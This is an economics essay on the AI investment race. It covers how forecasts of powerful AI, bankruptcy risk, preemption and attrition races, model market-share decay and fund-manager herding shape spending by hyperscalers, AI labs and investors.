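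### Why shorter forecasts make delay look worse

Zuckerberg's example leaves out the opposite error, in which Meta builds for superintelligence in three years and it takes five. If Meta spent $200 billion entirely on chips and they sat idle for the extra two years, it would lose about $67 billion of their value if chips last six years, or about $133 billion if they last three.

Whether Meta should risk that loss depends on how likely the early date is. Suppose Meta thinks there is a one-in-four chance of superintelligence in three years, and otherwise expects it in five. Building early then makes sense if being in position is worth more than about $200 billion, assuming the chips last six years, or $400 billion if they last three. If the chance is one in twenty, being in position must be worth at least $1.3 trillion, or $2.5 trillion with the shorter chip life. Someone who expects powerful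 AI soon can therefore justify the same purchase even if they think being in position is worth much less.

The effect is similar in the capacity rule. Suppose a company expects demand of 10 to 30 units. A spare unit costs it 1, and a missed sale costs 1, plus another 10 if powerful AI arrives before the company can catch up. With no chance of that, it should build 20 units. With a 10% chance, a missed sale costs 2 on average, and it should build about 23. With a 30% chance, a missed sale costs 4 on average, and it should build 26. The forecast may also raise the range of possible demand. If the company comes to expect demand of 20 to 60 units, with the same 30% chance, it should build 52.

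Many AI timelines have shortened. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project (2026), reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. But in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. An executive who accepted Erdil's date could let rivals buy the next two generations of chips and still have time to build.

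Very short forecasts favour some kinds of spending over others, however. A data centre that opens in 2029 can't help a company win a race that ends in 2027, although it could run the resulting systems afterwards. An executive who really expected powerful AI next year would pay a great deal for chips available now, but might be less eager to start a data centre that takes three years to build.

### The danger of buying too early

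Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects very powerful AI soon but warns against buying too much computing power. In a February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he didn't buy more. Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. Two more years of such growth would bring it to about $1 trillion, so Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing power starting at the end of 2027. But if revenue then came to "even $800 billion", The Decoder quotes him as saying, there would be "no hedge on earth" against bankruptcy.

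If Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach about $250 billion and cover only a quarter of the bill. To avoid that shortfall, Amodei accepts that the company may be unable to serve all the customers who want its models, according to Fortune (2026). He accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending without understanding the risk.

The simple capacity rule leaves out this danger because it assumes that each spare unit costs as much as the one before. For a company with limited cash, the sixth spare unit may cost far more than the first five put together. In the earlier example, where demand ranges from 10 to 30 units, suppose a lab goes bankrupt if more than five units are idle. If it builds 26 units, it fails whenever demand is below 21, which happens 55% of the time. To keep the chance of bankruptcy to 10%, it can build only 17. It must then accept running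 short about two times in three, even if a shortage costs four times as much as an ordinary surplus.

So a lab and a hyperscaler can agree about the technology and still be right to spend differently. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that Meta's survival does not depend on AI, but that OpenAI and Anthropic face an "open question" about how long they can keep raising money. His claim that underspending is the greater risk makes most sense for a company that would survive overspending.

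Anthropic has nevertheless made very large commitments since Amodei's interview. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 annualized to about $68 billion. Cape Fear Advisors estimates from the filing that Anthropic will owe about $45.8 billion under its longer-term arrangements in the year to September 2027. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX under two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which either side can end with 90 days' notice from early 2027. A further $213.8 billion of arrangements depend on the supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or include termination rights.

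Contracts that Anthropic can leave reduce the risk that surplus capacity would ruin it, and may be worth a higher price for that reason. But they also increase the risk of a shortage, because SpaceX can leave too, and it owns a competing AI developer. If SpaceX gave notice before the longer-term capacity was ready, Anthropic would be short of capacity again.

### Reasons to present the spending as forced

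Executives have to defend these budgets to shareholders, who can sell. In July 2026, Amazon's stock rose more than 9% in after-hours trading on the day the company announced faster cloud growth and raised its spending plan to $220 billion (Fortune, 2026). In October the cloud business was growing faster still and the plan was unchanged, but the shares fell 7% as investors worried about weak results elsewhere and about how much cash Amazon was using, according to D'Innocenzio. Executives can defend a bad cash figure more easily by saying that a rare opportunity required the spending than by presenting it as a choice Amazon could have made differently.

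Jassy made the same defence in October 2024, when Amazon expected to spend $75 billion in the year. He called AI "a maybe once in a lifetime opportunity", according to Fortune (2024). Two years later he used nearly the same phrase for a budget almost three times as large. He may have been right both times, but calling AI a rare opportunity doesn't explain why Amazon should spend $220 billion rather than $150 billion.

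Even if Amazon is forced to invest, Jassy's revenue forecast leaves it a wide choice of how much. He expects Amazon's cloud business, which now brings in about $184 billion a year, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years. Reaching a trillion in five years would take growth of about 40% a year. If the business grew by 40% for two years and then took another eight to get there at a steady rate, its annual revenue in 2031 would be about $530 billion. The capacity Amazon needs by then could therefore vary by nearly a factor of two within Jassy's forecast.

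Amazon and Alphabet also sell computing power to companies that are deciding whether to wait, and those companies will buy more if they come to believe that delay is dangerous. Zuckerberg has less need to persuade shareholders, since he controls most of Meta's votes, but he does need researchers. Wang's first advice to him was to concentrate on attracting exceptional people. Appearing willing to waste $200 billion could help convince them that they will have enough chips.

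David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, saw Pichai's and Zuckerberg's July 2024 remarks as confirmation that "game theory and FOMO" (fear of missing out), rather than revenue, were driving the spending. He may have been right, but executives who say in advance that overbuilding is a sensible mistake also give themselves an excuse for it. Zuckerberg told the story of his uncertain cheque on the day Meta released Muse Wonder, when the bet seemed to be paying off. In July, according to Dina, he had told staff that the bets had not come to fruition.

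Meta's internal discussions are better evidence than the public speeches, although they became public only because Zuckerberg and Wang described them. At an executive gathering in late 2025, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, repeatedly took Wang aside to warn him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", a much stronger phrase than "very unfortunate". Zuckerberg told Wang that Li had scared him a little. Meta's leaders seem to have taken the danger of overspending seriously but spent the money anyway.

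## How rivals' moves bring investment forward

A company that fears being late may still have good reasons to wait, because chips improve, costs fall, and uncertain demand becomes clearer. Those reasons weaken when a rival could take the opportunity first. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much earlier this threat makes firms invest, and they have also found cases in which rivals make each other wait.

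### Why a firm with no rivals would wait

Suppose a firm can spend 100 on a data centre that is equally likely to be worth 150 or 70, and it will learn which in a year. If it builds now, it gains 10 on average. If it waits, it will build only if the centre is worth 150, so it has a half chance of gaining 50. At a discount rate of 10% (the yearly return the firm requires on its money), that chance is worth about 23 today. The firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

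Waiting is valuable because the firm can't undo the investment. If it could sell the building for what it paid, it would lose little by building early and selling after bad news. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) is a standard treatment of such decisions. Economists call the opportunity to invest a real option because, like the holder of a share option, the firm can act later but doesn't have to.

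The option to wait is worth less if a rival can take the opportunity first. In this example, the firm should build now if it thinks a rival is more than 56% likely to take the opportunity within the year and leave it with nothing.

Falling costs also give a firm a reason to wait, even if it knows exactly what it will earn. They make it easier to see how a rival affects when the firm invests.

### Two firms and one prize

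Imagine a market in which the first firm to enter wins a prize worth 100 at the moment of entry, and the other firm gets nothing. Entry costs 200 today, and the cost falls by 30% a year. The discount rate is 10%, and both rates are continuous. A firm that enters after t years gains, in today's money:

100e^(−0.1t) − 200e^(−0.4t)

The first term is the discounted prize. The second is the discounted cost, which shrinks by 40% a year because entry gets cheaper and the firm pays later.

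| Years until entry | Cost of entry at that date | Gain in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | −100 |
| 2.3 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 27 |
| 6.9 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 33 |

A firm with no rival waits as long as delay saves more than it costs. After t years, further delay reduces the present value of the prize by 10e^(−0.1t) a year and that of the cost by 80e^(−0.4t) a year. These rates are equal when e^(0.3t) = 8, after 6.9 years. The firm then pays 25 for a prize of 100, and its profit of 75 is worth 37.5 today.

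If the firm has an identical rival and one of them plans to enter after 6.9 years, the other can enter a day earlier and take almost the whole 37.5. The first firm would then do better to enter a day before that, and so on. The entry date keeps moving earlier until it reaches 2.3 years, when entry costs exactly as much as the prize is worth. One firm enters then and the other stays out, and neither gains anything.

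Investing early to stop a rival from investing first is called preemption. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows that with two firms, the threat of preemption leaves the leader and the follower equally well off. This doesn't always hold with more than two firms.

The race in the example brings entry forward by 4.6 years and quadruples the cost of entering. Customers may benefit from getting the product sooner, but the firms lose the entire gain that one of them could have made by waiting.

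But the winner still earns its required 10%, so a race for a new prize can use up all the profit above a normal return but can't by itself explain why a firm would accept less. A firm might accept less if losing the race would also damage a business it already has. If the winner's entry costs the loser 20 in existing profits, each firm will pay up to 120 for a prize of 100. One of them enters after 1.7 years, and both end up about 17 worse off in today's money than if the market had never existed. A company with a large search or advertising business could be in this position if a rival's AI product threatened to replace that business.

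### Copying and head starts

The rush is weaker if the second firm gets part of the prize. Suppose it can copy the winner's product for free and take 20 of the 100. That narrows the gap between being first and being second, so the firms stop trying to invest before each other once the date is down to 4.0 years, and each gains about 13. A rule that paid the runner-up would work the same way. Fudenberg and Tirole find that if firms gain little enough from preemption, both may be able to adopt the technology together at a late date.

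A small advantage can also decide which firm wins before either one invests. If one firm's entry costs are 10% lower, it can enter just before 2.3 years and gain about 8, and its rival has no reason to spend anything. An outsider would see only one firm investing, but that firm still has to enter more than four years earlier than it would like, because its rival would enter if the first firm waited.

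Patent races can work like this too. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, find that a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can sometimes preempt its rivals, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, cite 1980s work on the same problem by Christopher Harris and John Vickers for the finding that firms that fall behind may become discouraged. Firms may therefore spend less in a race with a clear leader than in a close one.

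### When uncertainty makes both firms wait

Firms with rivals may even wait longer to invest than a firm would alone. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2000) models two firms that can each pay a fixed cost to start research on the same patent. Success comes at random, and the patent's value rises and falls unpredictably. The first firm to start researches alone until the other joins. If it hasn't succeeded by then, both firms are equally likely to win from that point.

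In this model, a firm that starts first is likely to make its rival start sooner, because the rival risks losing the patent by waiting. A firm that foresees this may hold back to avoid setting off the race. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the way and sprint only near the end.

Whether the firms race or wait depends partly on how much the patent's value fluctuates. The table applies Weeds's formulas to a case in which the discount rate is 10%, each active firm makes discoveries at a rate of 10% a year, and the patent's value has no upward or downward trend. It shows how many times the research cost the patent must be worth before a firm starts research. A firm with no rival would break even if the patent were worth twice the research cost.

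| Yearly volatility of the patent's value | A firm alone starts at | Two rivals start at |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.8 | 2.8 (leader) and 5.6 (follower) |
| 70% | 8.4 | 12.6 (both) |

At 40% volatility, the rival makes the leader start much sooner. At 70%, both firms wait until the patent is worth 50% more than a firm alone would require, and then start together. The early race is still possible at 70%, but Weeds assumes that the firms will settle on the outcome that is better for both. That may be too optimistic if each firm doubts that the other will wait.

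Demand for AI is very uncertain, which gives companies a reason to wait for each other before investing. They may have waited until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, then sprinted to invest because a rival had moved. But the release also showed them that customers existed, and that alone might lead a firm to invest.

AI companies must also decide which generation of chips to buy. In *Strategic investment in technological innovations*, Huisman and Kort (2003) study rivals who choose both when to invest and which technology to adopt. In the related model in *Strategic Technology Adoptation Taking into Account Future Technological Improvements*, firms ignore the next technology if it is unlikely to arrive soon. Better AI chips arrive regularly, but a hyperscaler has less reason to wait for them than a company that could buy only once, because it can buy this generation and the next.

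The race may be less destructive when firms invest repeatedly. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* considers two firms that keep adding capacity in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, they invest together at the date that is best for society. For a broad range of realistic parameter values, competition does not destroy their profits. The complete loss of the 37.5 in the earlier example is an extreme case because it depends on there being only one prize and the loser getting nothing.

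### How fast a leading model loses its customers

The strength of this pressure on AI companies depends on how much a lead is worth and how long it lasts. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured both with weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer. Its customers are mostly people building software, and they can switch models by changing one line of code.

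Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, using archived copies of OpenRouter's pages and OpenRouter's data service. They took prices and test scores from Artificial Analysis and combined the scores into a single measure of capability. A version's trained weights never change, so it can do the same work a year after its release. If it loses customers, that is probably mainly because they have found something better.

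Zhang and colleagues called a version "frontier" if it was in the top tenth for capability when it appeared. They tracked each frontier version's share of the marketplace's revenue from its fourth week, to give customers time to adopt it. The median version lost half of its share within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks and about 96% within a year. In programming, which accounts for half of the marketplace's traffic, share of use halved in nine weeks. It took about seven months to halve in role-play and did not fall in translation.

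Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the share that an older model lost. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers move between models from the same company. Price cuts explained almost none of the loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025. Four weeks after Anthropic released a newer version, it had only about a quarter of that share left.

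A version's revenue can fall much less than its market share. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold in a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than in its fourth week. But OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers did. In a market growing at their pace, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

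Customers on OpenRouter also switch more easily than most. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably change models more slowly. The figures are a good guide to the customers that rivals can win quickly, but would overstate the losses of a developer whose revenue comes mainly from long contracts.

Developers keep their positions much longer than their models do, because they carry data, methods and infrastructure into the next model. After a release puts a developer ahead of the other leaders, its lead in capability shrinks by 40% to 50% in a year, by a rough estimate. Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, but it kept releasing new models throughout. According to Zhang and colleagues' formula, a developer with a typical share would lose nearly nine tenths of that share within a year if it stopped releasing models.

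### Ahead, level or behind

A developer in this market may need to do more than keep up with its rivals. Zhang and colleagues consider three equally capable developers that each have 27% of the market, with the remaining 19% going to open-weight models and other alternatives. If one developer moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead in capability, its share rises to 46%, and if it falls 0.3 behind, its share drops to 14%. At the recent pace of progress, the frontier moves that far in about three and a half months.

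So moving ahead gains a developer 19 percentage points of market share, while falling behind loses only 13. If the extra cost of moving ahead equals the saving from falling behind, and rivals don't respond, staying level is never the best choice. Moving ahead is better when that amount is worth less than 19 points of market share, and falling behind is better when it is worth more than 13. At least one of these is always true, and between 13 and 19 points both are, which makes staying level the worst of the three options.

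The gain is larger than the loss because the developer starts with a fairly small share, which leaves many customers to win. A developer with 60% of the market would, on the same estimates, gain 17 points by moving ahead and lose 20 by falling behind, so it could sensibly stay level. The loss becomes larger than the gain once a developer's share passes one half.

Zhang and colleagues find no stable outcome in which equal rivals keep investing at the same steady rate, because three developers can't all be ahead of one another. In their calculations, a developer that is 0.3 standard deviations ahead invests enough to keep up with the frontier, while one that is 0.3 behind invests almost nothing, another case of the discouraged laggard.

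Meta did the opposite and increased its spending after Llama 4 disappointed. But it had cash from advertising and wanted the models for its own products, and Zhang and colleagues' calculation includes neither factor. The prediction may fit a lab that depends on model sales and investors' money better than it fits a hyperscaler.

### What the release race costs

Zhang and colleagues also built a two-developer game to study timing. The research frontier advances every month, and each developer decides whether to pay for a new release that matches the frontier or keep selling its old model. If a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four models a year, typically two months after its rival. They never release in the same month, and the lead changes eight times a year.

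Two developers that colluded to maximise their joint profit would each make only three releases a year. Competition therefore raises their combined spending on releases from 3.6% of the market's revenue to 4.8%. Zhang and colleagues also found stable outcomes when a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of revenue, and when it costs 4% or 6%. In all of them, competition adds roughly 1.2% to 1.6% of market revenue to the two developers' spending. When a release costs between 1% and 3% of revenue, the game has no stable outcome of this kind, because each developer keeps wanting to change its timing in response to the other.

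This race is much milder than the one that destroyed the whole 37.5, because the developer that is behind keeps some of its customers and can retake the lead with its next release. But the game leaves out the race to build data centres, which companies must start building years before they know how good their models will be. It could explain why developers release models more often, but not why four hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in a year.

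Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers invest too little from society's point of view. Part of what a developer gains from a better model is profit taken from rivals, which doesn't benefit society as a whole. But customers also get benefits beyond what they pay for, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit taken from rivals is only about three quarters of that extra benefit. The BIS working paper on the AI investment race concludes that developers invest too much, but it assumes that a few winners will dominate, whereas OpenRouter's customers keep moving between several developers. Zhang and colleagues' estimate leaves out any danger that a better model creates for the public.

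### How to tell preemption from other contests

Competition can also lead to heavy spending when nobody gains by being early. For example, two firms might split yearly profits of 100 equally, with each able to spend 20 on extra capacity. If only one spends, it takes 80 of the profits and has 60 left after paying for the capacity, while the other has 20. If both spend, they still split the profits equally and have 30 each. In this prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by spending, whatever the other does, but both would have 50 if neither spent.

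In a war of attrition, each firm wants the other to give way. If a copier could take half of the earlier prize of 100 for free, a firm that knew it had to go first would enter after 9.2 years and gain about 15, while the copier would gain about 20. Each firm would therefore wait, hoping the other would pay for entry. Firms already in a market can fight a similar war by accepting losses until one of them leaves.

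The same industry can produce either a preemption race or a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to invest first. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) studies a risky project in which the first investor gets a larger market share, but the second can learn from the first. The firms race if the market share matters more than the chance to learn, and wait if it matters less. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) compares the costs of innovating and imitating, and finds that a war of attrition is more likely when demand is very uncertain.

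| Contest | If the rival stopped for good, the firm would | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Wait for lower costs or better information | Early investment, with dates that move when a rival's plans change |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keep spending, because it would gain even more | Heavy spending by everyone, and promises of restraint that fail unless someone enforces them |
| War of attrition | Stop holding out, and enter or end its losses | Long delays or long losses, until one firm gives way |

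Asking what a firm would do if its rivals stopped spending can therefore identify preemption, but it can't distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from ordinary investment, because the firm would keep spending in both cases. A better way to tell those two apart is to ask whether the firm would welcome a limit that applied to every firm. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would, but one that was simply serving its own customers would have no reason to.

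An earlier study modelled the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which the players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) adds a shared catastrophe and instead models the decision of when to deploy a system once the race is under way. A company may have had a real choice about joining the race in 2022 and still feel unable to slow down now.

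The timing of model releases looks most like preemption. Anthropic released eight of the 30 frontier versions in the older part of Zhang and colleagues' data, a median of one week after a rival's frontier release. With random dates, the median gap would have been nearly four weeks. But eight releases is a small sample, and developers may have had other reasons to release models at similar times.

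The hyperscalers have all been raising their data-centre budgets together, which looks less like the preemption in Weeds's model, where the leader invests well before the follower. Such joint increases would fit a prisoner's dilemma, but they would also fit a shortage of capacity while every company has customers waiting.

The labs' losses look more like a war of attrition. OpenAI is spending about twice what it earns, and Zuckerberg has questioned how long it and Anthropic can keep raising money. If each lab is partly waiting for the others to run out of money, a lab that raised a large sum would discourage its rivals even before spending any of it.

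A serious setback at one company could help show which contest the hyperscalers are in. If they are trying to preempt each other, the others should feel able to slow down once they know a rival will be late. Microsoft's delayed deliveries in 2026 were too small to test this, since they cut only $5 billion from a $175 billion plan.

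## Why investors fund spending they doubt, and when they stop

A lab can keep losing money only while investors keep funding it, and many professional investors think companies are spending too much. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, those who thought companies were overinvesting outnumbered those who thought the opposite by a record 38 percentage points, according to 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). Yet more of the managers were still overweight in technology shares than underweight. Fear of being left behind could explain this too, because clients compare fund managers with one another much as investors compare AI companies.

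### A manager who expects AI shares to fall

Suppose AI shares make up 30% of a stock market index. A fund manager gives them a 35% chance of rising 60% over the next year and a 65% chance of falling 45%, so she expects them to lose 8.25% on average. She expects all other shares to stay where they are. Her clients will dismiss her if her fund trails the index by more than 10 percentage points.

| Share of her fund in AI | If AI shares rise, compared with the index | If AI shares fall, compared with the index | Chance of dismissal | Clients' average return |
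|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −18 points | +13.5 points | 35% | 0% |
| 13.3% | −10 points | +7.5 points | 0% | −1.1% |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0% | −2.5% |
| 60% | +18 points | −13.5 points | 65% | −5.0% |

If the fund manager owns no AI shares and they rise, the index gains 18%, her fund gains nothing and she loses her job. Her job is safe whatever happens if she holds between 13.3% and the index's 30%. Even the smallest safe holding loses her clients 1.1% a year on average, or $110 million on a $10 billion fund. If they would dismiss her for trailing the index by 5 points, she would need to hold at least 21.7%.

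The rule has no effect on her while AI shares make up less than a sixth of the index, but above that level it requires her to hold more as their weight grows. If AI shares doubled in price and the others didn't change, AI would make up 46% of the index. Her AI holding would grow to about 24% of her fund, but the rule would require 29%, so she would have to buy more at twice the old price.

She might still stay out if the reward for being right were large enough. She has a 65% chance of beating the index by 13.5 points, which could bring her a bonus and new clients. Staying out is better for her than matching the index if that success is worth more than 54% of what she would lose by being dismissed. Real clients also rarely follow a fixed rule, and some choose managers because their portfolios differ from the index.

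Most of her purchases put no money into data centres, because she buys her shares from other investors. But her buying helps hold up the share price, and a company with a high share price can raise more money by selling new shares and can pay its staff with fewer shares.

### Being wrong in company

Clients might judge managers this way because they can't easily tell skill from luck. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may ignore their own information and copy other managers' investments, which is called reputational herding.

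In their model, two managers, here called Ana and Ben, decide one after the other. Suppose half of all managers are skilled, but nobody knows which ones, not even the managers themselves. Skilled managers' research is right 80% of the time, and unskilled managers' research is right 50% of the time. Before any research, AI shares have a 60% chance of gaining 30% and a 40% chance of losing 60%, for an expected loss of 6%.

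Ana's research is favourable and raises her estimate of the chance of a gain to 74%. She expects to make about 6%, so she buys. Ben's research is unfavourable, but he can infer from Ana's purchase that hers was favourable. The two results cancel out, so he again expects to lose 6%. His clients would want him not to buy.

But Ben wants employers to think he is skilled. If they take his decision as a sign of what his research found, they will put the chance that he is skilled at 62% if he turns out to be right and 29% if he turns out to be wrong. Buying has a 60% chance of being right, so their estimate will average 48% if he buys and 42% if he stays out. He therefore buys, as he would have done if his research had been favourable. Employers learn nothing about him from his decision, and both managers have bought the shares because of one manager's good news.

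Scharfstein and Stein thought this would happen only if skilled managers tended to make the same mistakes, so that disagreeing with a colleague made a manager look less skilled. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that shared mistakes strengthen herding but are necessary for it only in a special case. Ben copies Ana even though their mistakes are independent. Copying always starts if the line of managers is long enough.

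Managers may also copy each other because they think the others know something. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare the model with work from 1992 by Abhijit Banerjee and others, in which people invest their own money and care only about profit. These people still copy, because once enough others have bought, the purchases seem to be stronger evidence than anything one newcomer knows. So the fact that many funds hold AI shares doesn't show that their managers fear for their jobs.

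Reputational herding explains Ben's purchase better if he privately expects a loss, but outsiders can't see what he expects. A survey comes closer to showing this, since managers can admit their doubts without their clients finding out.

### Staying until others leave

Other sceptics stay invested because they expect to make money before prices fall. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), professional investors know that shares are overpriced and that the price will eventually collapse, but they hold on because it is still rising and they hope to sell just before the collapse.

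Suppose overpriced AI shares are gaining 3% a month more than cash and would fall 40% in a crash. An investor who can sell at any time should keep them for another month if she thinks the chance of a crash in that month is below about 7%. If the shares have risen so far that they would fall 60% in a crash, she should sell once the chance reaches about 5%.

That chance is hard to estimate. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, the price collapses only when enough investors have sold, and they discover the overpricing at different times. Suppose it takes a year for all of them to notice, and the price will collapse once a third have sold. After four months, enough investors have noticed to end the bubble by selling. But someone who has only just noticed can't tell whether she is among the first or the last, so she waits. Others do the same, so the bubble can last long after everyone knows about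 it.

News or a sharp fall in price can then affect investors more than the information it contains would on its own, because they all see it at once and can expect each other to act on it. If investors in AI are behaving this way, funding may seem secure for years and then disappear within weeks, without any new information about whether the data centres will be profitable.

Abreu and Brunnermeier describe two fund managers from the internet boom of the late 1990s. Julian Robertson, who ran the Tiger hedge fund, thought technology shares were irrationally priced and refused to buy them. Much like the manager who trails the index by 18 points, he was right about the shares but his returns fell behind, and the fund closed. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, also thought the shares were overvalued but owned them. He misjudged when the boom would end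 ("We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth") and resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses.

But Druckenmiller expected to gain from holding on, while the manager in the example expects a loss. The model also assumes that less careful buyers are keeping the shares overpriced, and investors disagree about whether that is true of AI shares. Finally, the model fits only investors who can sell quickly. A venture fund with a stake in an unlisted lab can't easily sell just before a crash.

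### The fear of being poorer than the neighbours

People investing their own savings have no clients to dismiss them, but they may still care how they do compared with others. *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2007) showed that rational, cautious people can put so much money into a risky technology that its expected return becomes negative.

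Investors may buy shares they expect to lose money on because they compete with other people for things in limited supply, such as houses in a good area. Suppose a saver has $100,000 and wants a house whose price will match her neighbours' average savings. Her neighbours also had $100,000 each and put it all into the AI shares from the earlier example. If the shares rise, the house will cost $160,000, and if they fall, it will cost $55,000. If she keeps her money in cash, she has a 35% chance of being $60,000 short. If she buys the shares too, she will have exactly enough either way. The shares work like insurance for her, and their expected loss of $8,250 is the premium.

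DeMarzo put it more simply in a Stanford GSB article (2007): "Investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich." This fear reinforces itself, because the saver needs the insurance only if her neighbours have bought the shares, and her own purchase gives them more reason to buy too.

Some laboratory evidence supports the theory. Haruvy, in *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets*, found that bubbles in experimental markets were larger when participants knew the highest payoff in their market than when they knew the lowest. But laboratory participants don't have to live near the winner, and the result may have an explanation that doesn't involve competition for houses. Haruvy suggests that people who see a winner may feel that they are losing and take more risk to catch up.

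All three theories predate the AI boom, and none of this work measures how much AI investment comes from fear. Reputational herding applies to employees who manage other people's money, riding a bubble to hedge funds that can sell quickly, and concern for relative wealth to savers. None of the three applies to someone who buys an index fund because it is cheap and never thinks about AI.

### Backing every rival

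Some fund managers openly argue that shareholders should accept the spending. David Eiswert, a portfolio manager at T. Rowe Price, calls it a "competitive necessity". In *Why the AI capex cycle is built to persist* (2026), he argues that each hyperscaler does best by investing heavily whatever its rivals do, even if returns on individual projects fall. In January he thought the spending could continue for two or three years before "its first true test". He also listed signs that it might be ending, including harder access to capital, an easing shortage of chips and power, and weaker gains from adding computing power.

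That may explain why a company keeps spending, but it isn't a reason to own the company. If every hyperscaler has to spend just to keep its place, an investor who owns all of them funds all the spending and gains little when one of them wins. That investor would be better off if they all slowed down. Eiswert's answer is to pick the companies that can turn spending into profit. An index investor doesn't pick, but probably owns the chip makers too, and so recovers some of the money the hyperscalers waste through Nvidia's profit.

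Private investors can also back several labs at once, as Amazon has with Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose three labs are competing, and a $10 million stake bought today will be worth $50 million in the winner and nothing in the other two. An investor who puts $10 million into each spends $30 million and gets back $50 million whichever lab wins. She doesn't need to know which lab is best, or even think any particular lab is likely to succeed.

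But her money also increases competition by keeping three labs in the race. If that competition halves the winner's value, she gets back only $25 million, a loss her own funding helped cause. She can't prevent this by backing only one lab if other investors will fund the rest.

Suppliers have another reason to invest. If a chip maker puts $100 million into a customer that spends it all on the chip maker's chips, which cost $30 million to make, the chip maker earns a $70 million profit on the sale. It breaks even if its stake is worth $30 million, so it can sensibly pay a price that no ordinary investor would. Earlier in 2026, Nvidia put $2 billion into CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026).

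This works only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. When chips are scarce, a sale to CoreWeave may replace a sale to someone else, in which case the $70 million is no longer a reason to invest. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that in November, companies that rent out chips had customers queuing for years ahead. Nvidia may have had other reasons to invest, such as wanting more customers besides the hyperscalers, some of which design their own chips.

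### Alphabet's worst day

On October 29, 2026, the day after Alphabet published third-quarter results showing that it was using up cash faster, its main class of shares fell 12.6%. It was the shares' worst day since they began trading in 2004, and it cut the company's value by about $482 billion. Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) links the fall to worries about whether AI investment will pay off and to the rising cost of borrowing.

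Alphabet had also reported that search revenue grew 12%, below the 15% analysts expected and down from 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*). Search pays for much of what Alphabet does, so slower growth would have hurt the shares even if the company had never built an AI data centre.

Several details suggest that search mattered more. Alphabet left its 2026 spending plan unchanged, so the size of the budget was not news, and its cloud revenue more than doubled. Four out of five shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose that day. One was KLA, which makes equipment for chip factories and gained 5.5% after reporting strong results. If investors had turned against AI spending in general, they would probably have sold KLA too.

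Justin Post, who covers Alphabet for Bank of America, cut his target price by 11.6%, from $430 to $380. Most of the cut came from valuing the shares at 24 times earnings instead of 27, and he cited the slowdown in search. So an analyst who still recommended the shares could explain nearly the whole fall without losing faith in AI investment.

The two explanations may be connected. MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) describes growing concern that AI is making it harder for Alphabet to earn money from searches. Google now puts AI summaries above many search results, but so far it shows advertisements in them only in some countries. Post and a colleague thought the summaries had slowed growth slightly, but attributed most of the slowdown to a comparison with an unusually strong quarter. If AI does weaken search, shareholders will have less income to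 fund the data centres, but Alphabet will have more reason to build them, because it will need a new business to replace search.

Amazon's shares also fell after its October results, although they had risen in July when it announced faster growth and a larger budget. Investors seem willing to accept a large budget as long as growth beats their expectations, so the limit on their patience depends on results at least as much as on spending.

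### What fund managers told Bank of America

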